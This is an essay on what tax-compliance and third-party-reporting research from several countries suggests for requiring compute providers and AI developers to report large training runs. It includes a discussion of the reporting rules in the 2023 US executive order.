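Audits are least reliable for the people with the most income to hide. One reason is that very few people report incomes of $5 million or more, so a random sample contains few of them. The IRS warns that if a handful of them account for most of the evasion in the group, the sample may not include any of that handful.

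Suppose one in 200 very rich taxpayers hides an enormous sum and the IRS audits 50 of them at random. The chance that it misses every big evader is 0.995^50, or about 78 percent. In most years the estimate of undeclared income would be too low, and occasionally it would be far too high. There are even fewer large AI developers, so a regulator would learn little from checking a random few and would do better to check them all.

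The other reason is that rich people can pay for better concealment. Guyton and colleagues (2021) argue in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* that random audits miss most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses that pass their profits to their owners untaxed. These arrangements have a fixed setup cost, so they are worthwhile only when there is a lot of tax to save. After correcting for the missed evasion, the researchers estimate that unreported income rises from 7 percent of true income in the bottom half of the population to more than 20 percent in the top 1 percent. About 6 percentage points of the top figure come from sophisticated evasion that the audits didn't detect. The correction depends on assumptions about income that no auditor has seen, so its exact size is uncertain, but its direction seems right.

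US reporting duties mostly depend on the type of activity. Blank and Glogower (2023) argue in *The Tax Information Gap at the Top* that this leaves the IRS with too little information about high earners, who can avoid the matching system by moving their money into activities that third parties don't report.

Audits can also overstate how much goes undeclared. The IRS assumes that its examiners never do this, and it includes cases where the taxpayer didn't respond. It acknowledges that the final bill may be smaller after appeals and lawsuits, particularly for large corporations and people with high incomes.

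A large AI developer has more in common with these taxpayers than with a nurse, since it has expert lawyers and could gain a lot from a single successful concealment. Yet the US evidence is weakest for large companies. The IRS bases its projection for corporations with at least $10 million in assets on audits of tax years 2005–2011. It chose those audits by risk, not at random, so it has to correct for the selection statistically. The IRS adjusts its estimates for individuals to account for what examiners failed to detect, but it doesn't do this for corporations. It also has no reliable way to estimate the tax lost when corporations don't file.

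## Tax experiments: what happens when a new reporting duty begins

Four studies, from Chile, Brazil, Ecuador and the United States, come closer to showing cause and effect than random audits do, because they follow the same businesses as a government begins to collect reports or threatens to check them. Only the Chilean study used random assignment.

### When the buyer keeps a record

Under a value-added tax (VAT), a firm pays tax on its sales minus its purchases. When a mill sells flour to a bakery, the bakery can deduct the flour from its own taxable sales, so it wants a receipt, and the sale ends up in both firms' books. When the bakery sells bread to a passer-by, the customer has no use for a receipt, and the bakery can easily leave the sale out of its books. Many firms sell to both businesses and consumers.

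Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, used this difference to test whether a buyer's record makes the seller more honest. Working with her, the Chilean tax authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, mostly in December 2008. The letter told each firm that it had been selected for analysis and might be summoned for an audit if the authority found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms got no letter. The median VAT payment rose by about 12 percent among firms that got the audit letter, and the effect wore off over about 15 months. A letter praising Chile's high tax compliance had little effect, and one about the authority's website had none.

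Among the 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms, the letter made firms 1.33 percentage points more likely to declare higher consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the change was 0.12 points, too small to tell apart from zero.

An auditor finds a hidden sale more easily if the buyer has a record of it. So if firms had been hiding sales to consumers and sales to other firms equally, the threat of an audit should have had more effect on declared sales to other firms. It had less, which suggests that firms were already declaring most of those sales. This inference isn't certain, because only the letters were assigned at random, and sales to consumers differ from sales to firms in more ways than the paper trail.

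Smaller firms also reacted more strongly to the letter. This fits the agency model, in which large firms hide less because more employees know the true figures. But small firms sell more to consumers, and in one of Pomeranz's calculations this explains almost two-thirds of the difference.

Most Chilean firms didn't send their purchase records to the government but kept them in handwritten books, which an inspector saw only during an audit. So a record can apparently improve honesty even if the buyer keeps it until the authority asks for it. This somewhat supports letting compute providers keep their records until a regulator asks for them, as Heim and colleagues suggest, though that works only if developers think a request is likely.

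In Brazil, the state of São Paulo tried to give shoppers the same interest in getting a receipt that a business has when it buys supplies. From October 2007, shoppers who gave the cashier their taxpayer number could get back part of the shop's tax, worth about 1 percent of the purchase on average. From late 2008, each $50 of spending also earned them a lottery ticket. They could check online whether a shop had reported their receipts, and complain if it hadn't.

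*Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) compares retailers with wholesalers, which sell mostly to other firms, using data on 605,994 firms from 2004 to 2011. Reported revenue followed similar trends in both groups until the scheme began. Retailers' reported revenue then rose by at least 21 percent relative to wholesalers' over four years. The true effect is probably larger, because some consumers buy from wholesalers and could claim the rewards there.

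A shop could respond by offering customers a discount to go without a receipt. But it would have to make this deal with many customers, any of whom could report it. Naritomi found larger effects in sectors with many customers and small purchases, where such deals are hardest to keep up. She also found that firms reported about 3 percent more revenue after the first complaint against them. With AI, a developer would need one or two compute providers to stay silent, so the risk of being reported would have to come from the providers' own employees.

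### Moving the misstatement to another line

Ecuador taxes companies on their profit, so a company can reduce its tax by understating revenue or overstating costs. The tax authority could estimate a company's revenue from its customers' purchase records, card payments, customs data and bank records. In 2011 and 2012 it compared these estimates with returns for 2008 to 2010 and sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than third parties reported. The notices asked the companies to file amended returns.

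Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied how companies responded to notices that their declared revenue was below the tax authority's figure. Some companies raised their declared revenue, and when the notice stated the authority's figure, they added 93 cents for every dollar of the gap. But they also added 96 cents of costs for every dollar of added revenue, so taxable profit rose by only about 4 cents per dollar. The notices concerned past years, so companies could change only what they declared, not what they had bought or sold.

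An invented company has $500,000 of revenue and $300,000 of costs. It declares $330,000 of revenue, but third parties have reported $430,000. When notified of the gap, it reacts as the Ecuadorian companies typically did, except that it closes the whole gap. For simplicity, profit is taxed at 25 percent.

| | True figures | Declared before the notice | Declared after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
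| Revenue | $500,000 | $330,000 | $430,000 |
| Costs | $300,000 | $300,000 | $396,000 |
| Taxable profit | $200,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |
| Tax at 25 percent | $50,000 | $7,500 | $8,500 |

The company's declared revenue now agrees with the third-party reports, so the authority finds nothing wrong when it matches the two. But the company still hides $166,000 of profit, down from $170,000. Most of the misstatement has moved from revenue to costs, where the authority would need a full audit to find it.

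Carrillo and colleagues think that correcting careless returns explains little of what the real companies did. More than a quarter of the companies that received notices had originally declared no revenue, an omission that is hard to make by accident. The added costs closely tracked the added revenue, even when the sums ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies most often put the extra costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority can't easily check.

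Some of the added costs may be genuine, though. In 26 percent of all returns, companies declared lower costs than third parties had reported for them. A company that wants to look small, or to show a plausible profit margin, has reason to hide costs along with revenue. When a notice forces it to declare more revenue, it can also declare real costs that it had left out. Whether or not the added costs were genuine, the companies corrected the revenue figure, which the authority could check, and their tax hardly changed.

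The study compares each company's return before and after the notice, without a randomly chosen control group. But fewer than 1 percent of the companies that received no notice amended their returns, so the notices very probably caused the changes.

American sole proprietors, people who run a business in their own name, behaved somewhat similarly. Since 2011, card processors and payment platforms have had to report businesses' gross electronic receipts to the IRS on Form 1099-K. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (2017), by Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, examined the returns of all sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012. The overall effect of the new form was small, and only about 5 percent of sole proprietors received one in the first year.

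Slemrod and colleagues then looked at businesses that declared receipts equal to the amount on the form or just above it. About one in ten businesses declared an amount within 5 percent of the form. Such a close match is suspicious because most shops take some cash, and refunds, gift cards and sales tax also tend to make true receipts differ from the amount on the form, though an online-only seller may have an innocent reason for a match. Within this group, the form raised declared receipts by up to 24 percent and declared expenses by up to 13 percent. These percentages have different bases, so they don't directly show how much of the increase in receipts was offset by higher expenses, but Slemrod and colleagues describe the offset as large. The extra expenses were mainly declared under "Other Expenses".

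The 24 percent figure doesn't apply to all businesses that take cards, because the researchers chose the group partly by how its members reacted. They also had no audit results, so they couldn't tell which of the new expenses were false. *Information Reporting and Tax Compliance*, another study of the same tax form, found significant effects on compliance that varied between types of business reporting.

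The São Paulo shops also declared more purchases, but not enough to cancel out the extra revenue. Naritomi estimates that their tax liabilities rose by 25.9 percent. Under a VAT, one firm's purchase has to be another firm's sale, so a shop that invents a purchase risks a mismatch with the supplier's books. Income tax has no such check on "other" expenses. How much taxpayers can shift their misreporting to another line of the return therefore depends on whether someone else reports that line too.

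American taxpayers can claim a tax exemption for a dependant, such as a child. When Congress began to require the dependant's Social Security number with each claim, 7 million claims disappeared, most of them fraudulent, according to a 1991 study that Slemrod and colleagues cite. Taxpayers who had invented a child couldn't easily get the same tax break by changing another number on the return.

A developer could misreport its computing by moving some of it from one line of its filing to another. Suppose that a regulator requires developers to report any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, and that a compute provider reports a customer's total usage of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer used 2 × 10^26 of this on one run. It declares the correct total, but attributes only 0.9 × 10^26 to its largest run and the rest to small experiments and to serving its users. Because the developer's total matches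 the provider's, comparing the two would not reveal the large run.

The provider's report would reveal this only if it also showed how the developer divided up its computing. Otherwise the regulator would have to inspect the developer's records, as Ecuador would have had to audit the costs. A rule on total computing use over a quarter would be easier to enforce than a rule on single runs, because the developer would have fewer categories to move computing between. But it would also apply to companies that mostly serve finished models, which may not concern the regulator.

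### Whether to tell the company the figure

The Ecuadorian notices differed in how much detail they gave, which is relevant to a practical question for AI oversight. For the 2008 returns, the tax authority told companies only that it had found more revenue than they had declared. For 2009 and 2010, it stated the amount.

| | Notice without the figure (2008) | Notice with the figure (2009 and 2010) |
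|---|---|---|
| Share of amending companies that matched the figure exactly | 6% | 39% and 35% |
| Revenue added per dollar of gap, among companies that raised revenue | 36 cents | 93 cents |

Companies that didn't know how much the authority had found guessed low, though one might expect them to confess everything to be safe. The difference between rounds is large, but part of it may come from the companies themselves, because the authority changed its selection somewhat and didn't assign companies to rounds at random.

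Telling companies the third-party figure also has a drawback. In Ecuador, third parties reported only part of a company's revenue and missed most cash sales to consumers, so the figure was a minimum. A company that declared exactly that amount was probably still hiding some revenue. The American businesses that declared the amount on their 1099-K may also have been hiding cash sales.

This strengthens the earlier concern about sending a developer the provider's figure to confirm. Unless providers report nearly all large runs, a regulator would do better to ask for the developer's filing first and reveal the provider's figure only if the two differ.

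### Reports that nobody follows up

Ecuador had been collecting digital purchase records since 2007, but until 2011 it used them only in special cases, such as audits of large companies. Companies seem to have realized that their returns were rarely checked against these records. On 24 percent of returns, they declared less revenue than third parties had reported. Where third parties had reported any revenue, only 3.8 percent of returns matched the reported amount exactly. In Denmark, where the tax authority systematically checks returns against third-party reports, people hide almost none of the income that third parties report. The two countries differ in many other respects, but the Ecuadorian figures strongly suggest that collecting reports is not enough.

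Sending a notice wasn't enough either. Only 10 to 20 percent of the companies the authority wrote to filed an amended return. Some e-mails went to dead addresses, but most companies apparently didn't respond. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it in person, and it had chosen e-mail because hand delivery was too expensive. Companies with large gaps were about as likely to respond as companies with small ones.

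Carrillo and colleagues calculate that the government would have collected another $193 million if every company in the 2009 and 2010 rounds had declared the revenue in its notice and changed nothing else. Companies that didn't amend their returns accounted for almost nine-tenths of that. Those that did amend accounted for only about $23 million, most of which was lost because they also reported higher costs. All three rounds together brought in about $2 million.

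In the earlier model, p is the chance that the authority both finds hidden income and acts on it. Companies knew from the notice that the authority had found the gap, but p stayed low because they didn't expect any consequences. If the penalty is 75 percent and a company sees a 20 percent chance of enforcement, p(1 + θ) is 0.35, so the company still gains on average by ignoring the notice.

In a second Chilean experiment, Pomeranz and the tax authority told a random half of 5,600 very small firms, mostly rural and all suspected of evasion, that an audit was coming. The warned firms' suppliers then became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while the warned firms' customers showed no change.

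This pattern makes sense under a VAT because a firm that expects an audit wants receipts for everything it buys, and each receipt makes it harder for a supplier to hide the sale. These firms had always been able to deduct purchases, but that had done little to keep them honest until an audit seemed likely. Pomeranz concludes that information needs credible deterrence to work. The evidence is thinner than in the letter experiment because delays and a large earthquake limited audits to 27 percent of the firms, so the authority learned the names of only 2,829 trading partners.

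The effect of auditing one developer could spread to its compute providers in a similar way. A provider has a reason to report accurately if it knows an inspector may soon compare its bills with a customer's accounts. But a regulator couldn't rely on letters alone for long. The Chilean authority didn't back its 102,000 letters with a matching increase in audits, and Pomeranz warns that repeated empty threats could damage the authority's credibility.

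### What reporting costs

For 2011, payment companies had to file about 10.3 million 1099-K forms covering $5.3 trillion of receipts. Slemrod and colleagues removed duplicates (some of which were corrections of earlier forms), forms with invalid taxpayer numbers and other problem cases, which left 7.4 million. Only 34 percent of these matched a sole proprietor in their data, mostly because the others went to partnerships and other kinds of business.

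Recipients also have to reconcile the form with their own accounts, because it shows gross payments and their accounts treat refunds and sales tax differently. The new duty confused many people at first, and the IRS waived penalties for 2011 for anyone who made a good-faith effort to comply. Its web pages about the form had more than 850,000 views from January to April 2012.

In São Paulo, shops had to send the government information on every receipt, and the state had paid shoppers over $1.1 billion in rebates and prizes by the end of 2011. Tax liabilities rose 25.9 percent, but tax revenue after rewards rose only 9.3 percent, because much of the reward money was paid for purchases that shops would have declared anyway.

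Compute reporting should cost much less in total than tax reporting, since providers would file few reports and already measure usage for billing. Checking how a developer divided its computing between runs would be the expensive part, because it requires skilled staff on both sides. Ecuador's experience suggests that a government that spends too little on these checks may get very little from the reports.

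### The US returns to its old threshold

Congress created the card-reporting duty in a 2008 housing law that had "absolutely nothing to do" with it, according to Taxgirl's tax blog post *Credit Cards, The IRS, Form 1099-K And The $19,399 Reporting Hole*. Card processors report payments of any size. For platforms such as PayPal, Congress in 2025 replaced the $600 threshold with the original one of more than $20,000 and more than 200 transactions in a year.

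A platform must report only if the seller passes both tests. A seller who receives $150,000 from 150 sales gets no form, and neither does one who receives $15,000 from 5,000 sales.

The case for the higher threshold is that a $600 limit catches many people who owe nothing. If someone sells an old sofa for $700 after paying $1,500 for it, the platform has to file a form and the seller may have to explain that there was no profit. Small platforms would need to collect taxpayer numbers from thousands of occasional sellers. The IRS would also find more mismatches, and it already pursues only a small fraction of them. The 1099-K research suggests the extra tax would be fairly modest, because sellers who have to declare more receipts can also declare more expenses.

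The 2025 law removed the report that would have let the IRS check this income, but left the income taxable. American audits found that people misreport more than half of the income on which third parties report little or nothing. A form may also bring people into the tax system. In the group that Slemrod and colleagues considered most sensitive to the form, up to 30 percent filed a return with business income for the first time. Without the form, honest sellers also lose a useful record.

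The higher threshold can remove reports that would otherwise be filed. When the 1099-K began, a business that paid an independent contractor $600 or more by cheque had to report the payment. If it paid through a platform, the 1099-K replaced that report, and the platform didn't have to file one until the contractor passed both $20,000 and 200 transactions. This is presumably the "reporting hole" in Taxgirl's title, since $19,399 is the difference between $601 and $20,000. A contractor below the threshold could keep the income from being reported to the IRS by asking to be paid through a platform.

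Unreported receipts can make the tax at stake look larger than it is. Suppose a seller takes in $15,000 on a platform, has $9,000 of real costs and is taxed at 20 percent, so the tax due is $1,200. Without a form, the seller declares nothing. With a form, the seller declares the $15,000 but claims $13,000 of costs, and pays $400. The form therefore raises $400 for the government, and collecting the other $800 depends on whether anyone checks the costs.

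## Tax and audit studies of reporters who are not independent or are abroad

A payment company gains nothing by understating a seller's receipts on a 1099-K, so the IRS can usually trust the form. Other reporters are harder to trust. An employer may share in the tax saved by a false report, an auditor may lose a client by being strict, and a foreign bank may be outside the tax authority's jurisdiction. Any of these problems could apply to a compute provider, depending on its ties to the developer and where its data centres are.

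### Wages that the employer and the worker both hide

Suppose a restaurant pays a cook 10,000 kroner in cash and neither reports it. If payroll tax is 14 percent and the cook would owe 30 percent in income tax, the two save 4,400 kroner between them. The restaurant can't deduct the wage from its profit, but this costs it nothing if the money came from cash sales it also hid. As with the hospital's false wage report, matching their reports would reveal no discrepancy.

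Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle (2021), in *Limits to third-party reporting*, looked for collusion between employers and employees to evade tax. Their experiment, designed with the Norwegian Tax Administration, randomly assigned firms to unannounced audits. An earlier version, *Collusive tax evasion by employers and employees*, gives the result for 2,462 firms. Firms assigned to an audit afterwards reported 18 percent more in wages than the control group, and the effect was stronger in firms with few employees.

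If the firms had already been reporting all wages, they would have had nothing to add after a visit. If a firm reported 1,000,000 kroner before the visit and 1,180,000 afterward, then unless it had begun to pay more, it had been hiding at least 15 percent of its wage bill.

In Denmark, audits didn't raise third-party-reported income, but that category left out wages that employers had never reported. The Danish auditors also examined individual taxpayers, while the Norwegian ones went to the workplace, where workers who aren't on the payroll are easier to spot.

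Higher wage reports don't prove that every worker had agreed to the arrangement. A cleaner who is afraid of losing the job may accept cash without wanting it. Either way, neither the worker nor the employer tells the tax authority about the money. The agency model also predicts the stronger effect in small firms, because few people there know the true wages.

Bjørneby and colleagues conclude that on-site audits can counteract this weakness relatively cheaply. The equivalent for AI would be an unannounced visit to a compute provider. An inspector would see only racks of chips, and would need the provider's usage logs and bills to learn who had used them.

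### Giving the worker a reason to want the truth

An employer can also report a worker but understate the wage. The worker then appears on the payroll, so an inspector who only counts workers finds nothing wrong.

Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías (2020), in *Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll Tax Compliance*, measured wage under-reporting in Mexico by comparing what firms reported to the social security agency with what workers told interviewers in a household survey. Workers have no obvious reason to exaggerate their pay to an interviewer, so if people in some group say they earn 8,000 pesos a month and their employers report 5,000, the employers are probably hiding the difference. They found extensive under-reporting by registered firms, with larger firms complying better.

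A pension reform in 1997 then tied pensions more closely to reported wages for younger workers than for older ones. A young worker whose employer reported 5,000 pesos instead of 8,000 could now expect a smaller pension, and so had a reason to object. After the reform, under-reporting fell among younger workers relative to older ones.

Comparing the two age groups helps to rule out other explanations, such as a recession or tougher inspections, which would presumably have affected the reported wages of both groups. The result also supports using the survey as a benchmark. If the gap between the two sources came only from people misremembering their pay, a new pension rule shouldn't have narrowed it for the young. In the 2013 version of the paper, Kumler and colleagues suggest that giving employees incentives and information can be an effective way to make employers' reports more accurate.

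The Mexican employer still sent in the report and still saved payroll tax by understating the wage, but the worker, who knew the true wage, now gained less from the lie.

A developer has no pension that depends on its compute provider's report, but a government could give it a similar reason to want that report. For example, the government could let a developer bid for public contracts only with models whose training runs a provider had reported. This would work best for companies that want government business, and it wouldn't help with a model that a developer means to keep secret.

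### When telling the truth costs the reporter something

Reporting honestly can be costly even for a reporter with no share in the evasion. Kotakorpi, Nurminen and Miettinen, in *Bearing the burden*, studied this in a laboratory market where people traded and reported their sales for tax. When only sellers reported, 28 percent of them reported truthfully. When buyers also reported, at no cost, 88 percent of sellers were truthful. When buyers had to bear a cost to report, 64 percent of sellers were truthful.

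A second report therefore raised honesty by 60 percentage points when it was free and by 36 points when it wasn't, so the cost removed two-fifths of the benefit. These were players in an experiment, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to companies. But the buyers had only a reporting cost to consider, while a compute provider could also lose the customer.

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to hire an environmental auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons of the year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

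Everyone involved seems to have known that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had strong formal safeguards. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and an audit firm could stay with the same plant for at most three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant would have cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

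In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator to change the auditors' terms for a randomly chosen group of about half the 473 plants. The other plants kept the old system.

| | Old system | New system | Effect on the auditor's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random | The plant couldn't replace a strict auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in no work |
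| Payment | The plant paid about 24,000 rupees | A central fund paid 45,000 rupees | Pay no longer depended on pleasing the plant, and it covered the cost of measuring |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced | A false reading was more likely to come to light and cost the auditor future work |
| Bonus, second year only | None | Pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy | The most accurate half of auditors earned the top rate |

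The colleges that repeated the readings never audited these plants, so they had no clients there to protect. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, to measure how far the auditors' figures were from the truth.

For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors under the old system reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 41 percent within it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one that passes without attracting attention. The American businesses that declared almost exactly the receipts on their 1099-K showed a similar pattern.

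Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new terms. Better auditors signing up for the new system therefore doesn't explain the change. The firms' staff evidently knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report what they found.

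Some false reporting continued under the new system. Of the auditors' particulate readings, 39 percent were still just below the limit, compared with only 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. The bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution had been gradually falling at the plants under the new system and jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. But the bonus began at all of these plants at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump.

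The measures probably worked better together than they would have separately. Without random assignment, plants would still hire their auditors, so even auditors who might be rechecked would want to be known as lenient. Without rechecks, better-paid auditors could take the extra money and keep inventing readings.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the average difference. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

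The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Plants slightly over the limit mostly stayed there, while the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution.

The regulator's response to violations probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it warned the plant of closure or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases. For readings up to 1.5 times the limit, it did so in less than 10 percent. A very dirty plant therefore risked much more by reporting accurately than a plant just over the limit did. In Ecuador, where companies expected no consequences, most didn't answer the tax authority's notices.

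Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and had a benefit of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Some of these changes would be easier to copy for AI than others. A regulator can't assign developers to compute providers at random, because the provider's main business is selling compute and the report is only a by-product. Paying the provider for its reports would do little, because it would still risk losing the customer's whole account.

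Rechecks are more promising. A regulator could choose and pay inspectors to compare a provider's reports with its usage logs and the developer's bills. Large runs are few enough that the regulator could recheck them all. The inspectors would need to be independent of both companies, as the engineering colleges were.

Random assignment in Gujarat also kept plants from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A regulator could get some of the same effect by applying the same reporting duty and rechecks to every provider. A developer would then gain little by threatening to switch providers, unless it could find one that the rules don't cover.

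### Moving the money to another haven

In August 2009, Switzerland agreed to give France information about bank accounts on request. Over the following months, one of the richest people in France and her wealth manager discussed what to do with two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. Someone had taped the conversations, newspapers covered them widely, and the money eventually went back to France.

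Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested whether other people with hidden accounts had the same idea. The Swiss agreement was part of a campaign by the G20, a group of large economies. In April 2009, the G20 urged each tax haven to sign at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information and threatened economic sanctions against those that didn't. By the end of the year, havens had signed more than 300 treaties.

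Almost a third of that year's treaties were between two havens. These counted towards the 12 but didn't help countries such as France find anyone's money. A network linking every haven with every country would have needed around 11,000 treaties.

The study used confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements on deposits in 13 havens from 2003 to 2011, broken down by the depositor's country of residence. After a country signed a treaty with a haven, its residents' deposits there fell by about 11 percent relative to deposits from countries without a treaty. Many of these deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to care about the treaty. If tax evaders owned half of the money, as the researchers assume, evaders' deposits fell by about 22 percent, and most of the hidden money stayed where it was.

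The money that left seems to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in havens that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, rose by 60 percent between 2007 and 2011, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15 percent. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

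Countries did not sign the treaties at random, so something else could have drawn money away from the havens that signed them. A general decline in banking at those havens is an unlikely explanation, because the treaties had no effect on deposits that banks hold with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion. The evidence that money moved to other havens is weaker than the evidence that it left the havens that signed. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for separate yearly changes in every country and every haven, they still found a modest fall in deposits after a treaty, but could no longer detect the shift to other havens.

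Swiss data suggest that few people left their money in place and started to declare it. In 2011, French residents earned 324 million francs of interest in Swiss accounts and chose to declare 33 million, or about 10 percent. The declared share had been rising across the European Union since 2006, but no faster in the countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland. The data leave out accounts held through companies, so the true declared share was probably lower.

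### When the authority has to ask first

The treaties had patchy coverage, and they also allowed only narrow requests. France could ask Switzerland for information about a specific taxpayer only if it already had documented reason to suspect that person. It couldn't ask for a list of all French residents with Swiss accounts.

Tax authorities made little use of this power. Johannesen and Zucman cite a 2011 GAO finding that the United States made only 894 requests from 2006 to 2010 under more than 80 treaties, or about two per treaty per year. In 2008, a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if each request had concerned a different client of that bank, the requests would have covered fewer than 5 percent of those clients. When the chance of detection is that low, people still gain by hiding money unless the penalty is very large.

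The Chilean evidence on VAT seemed to support leaving records with the third party until the authority asks for them. The evidence on the treaties may differ because a Chilean inspector could open any firm's purchase book during an audit and find sellers that nobody had suspected, while an authority using the treaties had to know most of the information already before it could request it.

If compute providers keep their records until someone asks for them, as Heim and colleagues suggest, the wording of the regulator's power would matter a lot. A power to ask about a named developer, on suspicion, would resemble the bank treaties and be of little use against a training run that the regulator had never heard of. A power to ask each provider for the records of all customers above a certain amount of compute would avoid this problem, but it would hardly differ from a standing duty to report.

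### Accounts in a company's name

Under the European Union's Savings Directive, which came into force in 2005, before the treaties, banks in 18 cooperating havens acted without waiting for a request. A bank in Jersey, for example, withheld 35 percent of the interest it paid to a French resident and passed three-quarters of that to France without revealing the customer's name. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that EU residents' deposits in participating havens fell by about a fifth. This fall was larger than the one the treaties caused, perhaps because the tax applied whether or not anyone suspected evasion.

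But Singapore, Hong Kong, the Bahamas and Bahrain didn't take part, and the money that treaties displaced went only to havens outside the directive.

The directive also didn't cover accounts in a company's name, even in the havens that took part. A French saver could set up a company in Panama within minutes, make it the owner of a Swiss account and escape the withholding tax. Almost a quarter of all deposits in havens officially belonged to owners in other havens, mostly because of such companies.

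The treaties also covered accounts held through such companies. Rules against money laundering require banks to know the real owner, and a bank had to name that person when it received a valid request. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that a treaty between France and Switzerland could have cut the Swiss deposits that French savers held this way by 45 percent. They had to assume how much of this money was French, because the data don't identify the real owners. Still, the estimate is far above the 11 percent for accounts in people's own names.

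Neither arrangement combined full coverage with regular reporting on the real owner. Such gaps mostly benefit the rich. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2017) matched leaked files from HSBC's Swiss bank and the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca to wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark, and found that evasion rises sharply with wealth.

### Automatic exchange

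Under automatic exchange, banks regularly report all covered accounts, and the home country's tax authority receives the data without having to suspect anyone. The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act works this way. It imposes a 30 percent withholding tax on certain payments from the United States to institutions that refuse to take part, which puts pressure on banks that US law couldn't otherwise reach. The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, sets up a similar exchange among many countries. Johannesen and Zucman argue that a comprehensive network of this kind could make offshore evasion impossible, but their data end in 2011, before either scheme took effect, so they couldn't test this prediction.

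The prediction also depends on tax authorities using the reports, but the IRS and Ecuador's tax authority did not pursue most domestic discrepancies. Reports from abroad are probably harder to use, because a foreign bank may not have the customer's correct taxpayer number and the IRS can't easily send the bank questions.

A training run is harder to move than a bank deposit because it needs thousands of chips in one place, and a country outside the rules may not have them. If the country does have them, the developer has to move only its data and software. A reporting duty that covered only some countries would give the others a reason to build data centres for customers who value privacy, much as the treaties brought deposits to Cyprus.

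A developer could also use the equivalent of the Panamanian company without leaving the country. Suppose providers must report any customer that uses more than 10^26 FLOP in a quarter. The developer sets up three companies, and each rents 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP from a different provider. Together they use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but no provider files a report. To catch this, the providers would have to find out who owns each company and report customers well below the threshold, and the regulator would have to add up the figures for companies with the same owner.

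## Legal texts: what developers and compute providers have been told to report

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included something close to an information return for AI. Compute providers would have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when the two rules for carrying out its reporting duties were still proposals. The laws in force today rely mainly on what developers report about themselves. A US export rule published in November 2026 requires companies to find out who rents AI chips abroad, but apparently not what the customers train on them.

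### Three reports under the 2023 order

The order covered developers, owners of large computing clusters, and compute providers with foreign customers.

A developer would report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones, along with the results of safety tests and its precautions against model theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

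Under the order, the owner of a cluster (a group of closely networked machines) would report the cluster's location and total computing power if it could perform 10^20 operations per second. This is a bit like a hospital reporting its total wages to the tax authority without naming the employees it paid.

The cluster threshold was high compared with the threshold for runs. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. But 30,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed can perform 10^26 FLOP in a little under 100 days. Only the developer would have to report that run, because the cluster would be too small for its owner to report.

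Commerce's proposed rule of January 2024, which covered compute providers, combined the training report with a customer-identification duty from an order President Trump issued in January 2021. A US provider would check who each foreign customer was and who owned it, and would certify its procedures to Commerce every year. If a foreign customer trained a large model, the provider would have to report this within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the model from theft. Foreign resellers of US computing power would report to the US provider, which would pass the information on.

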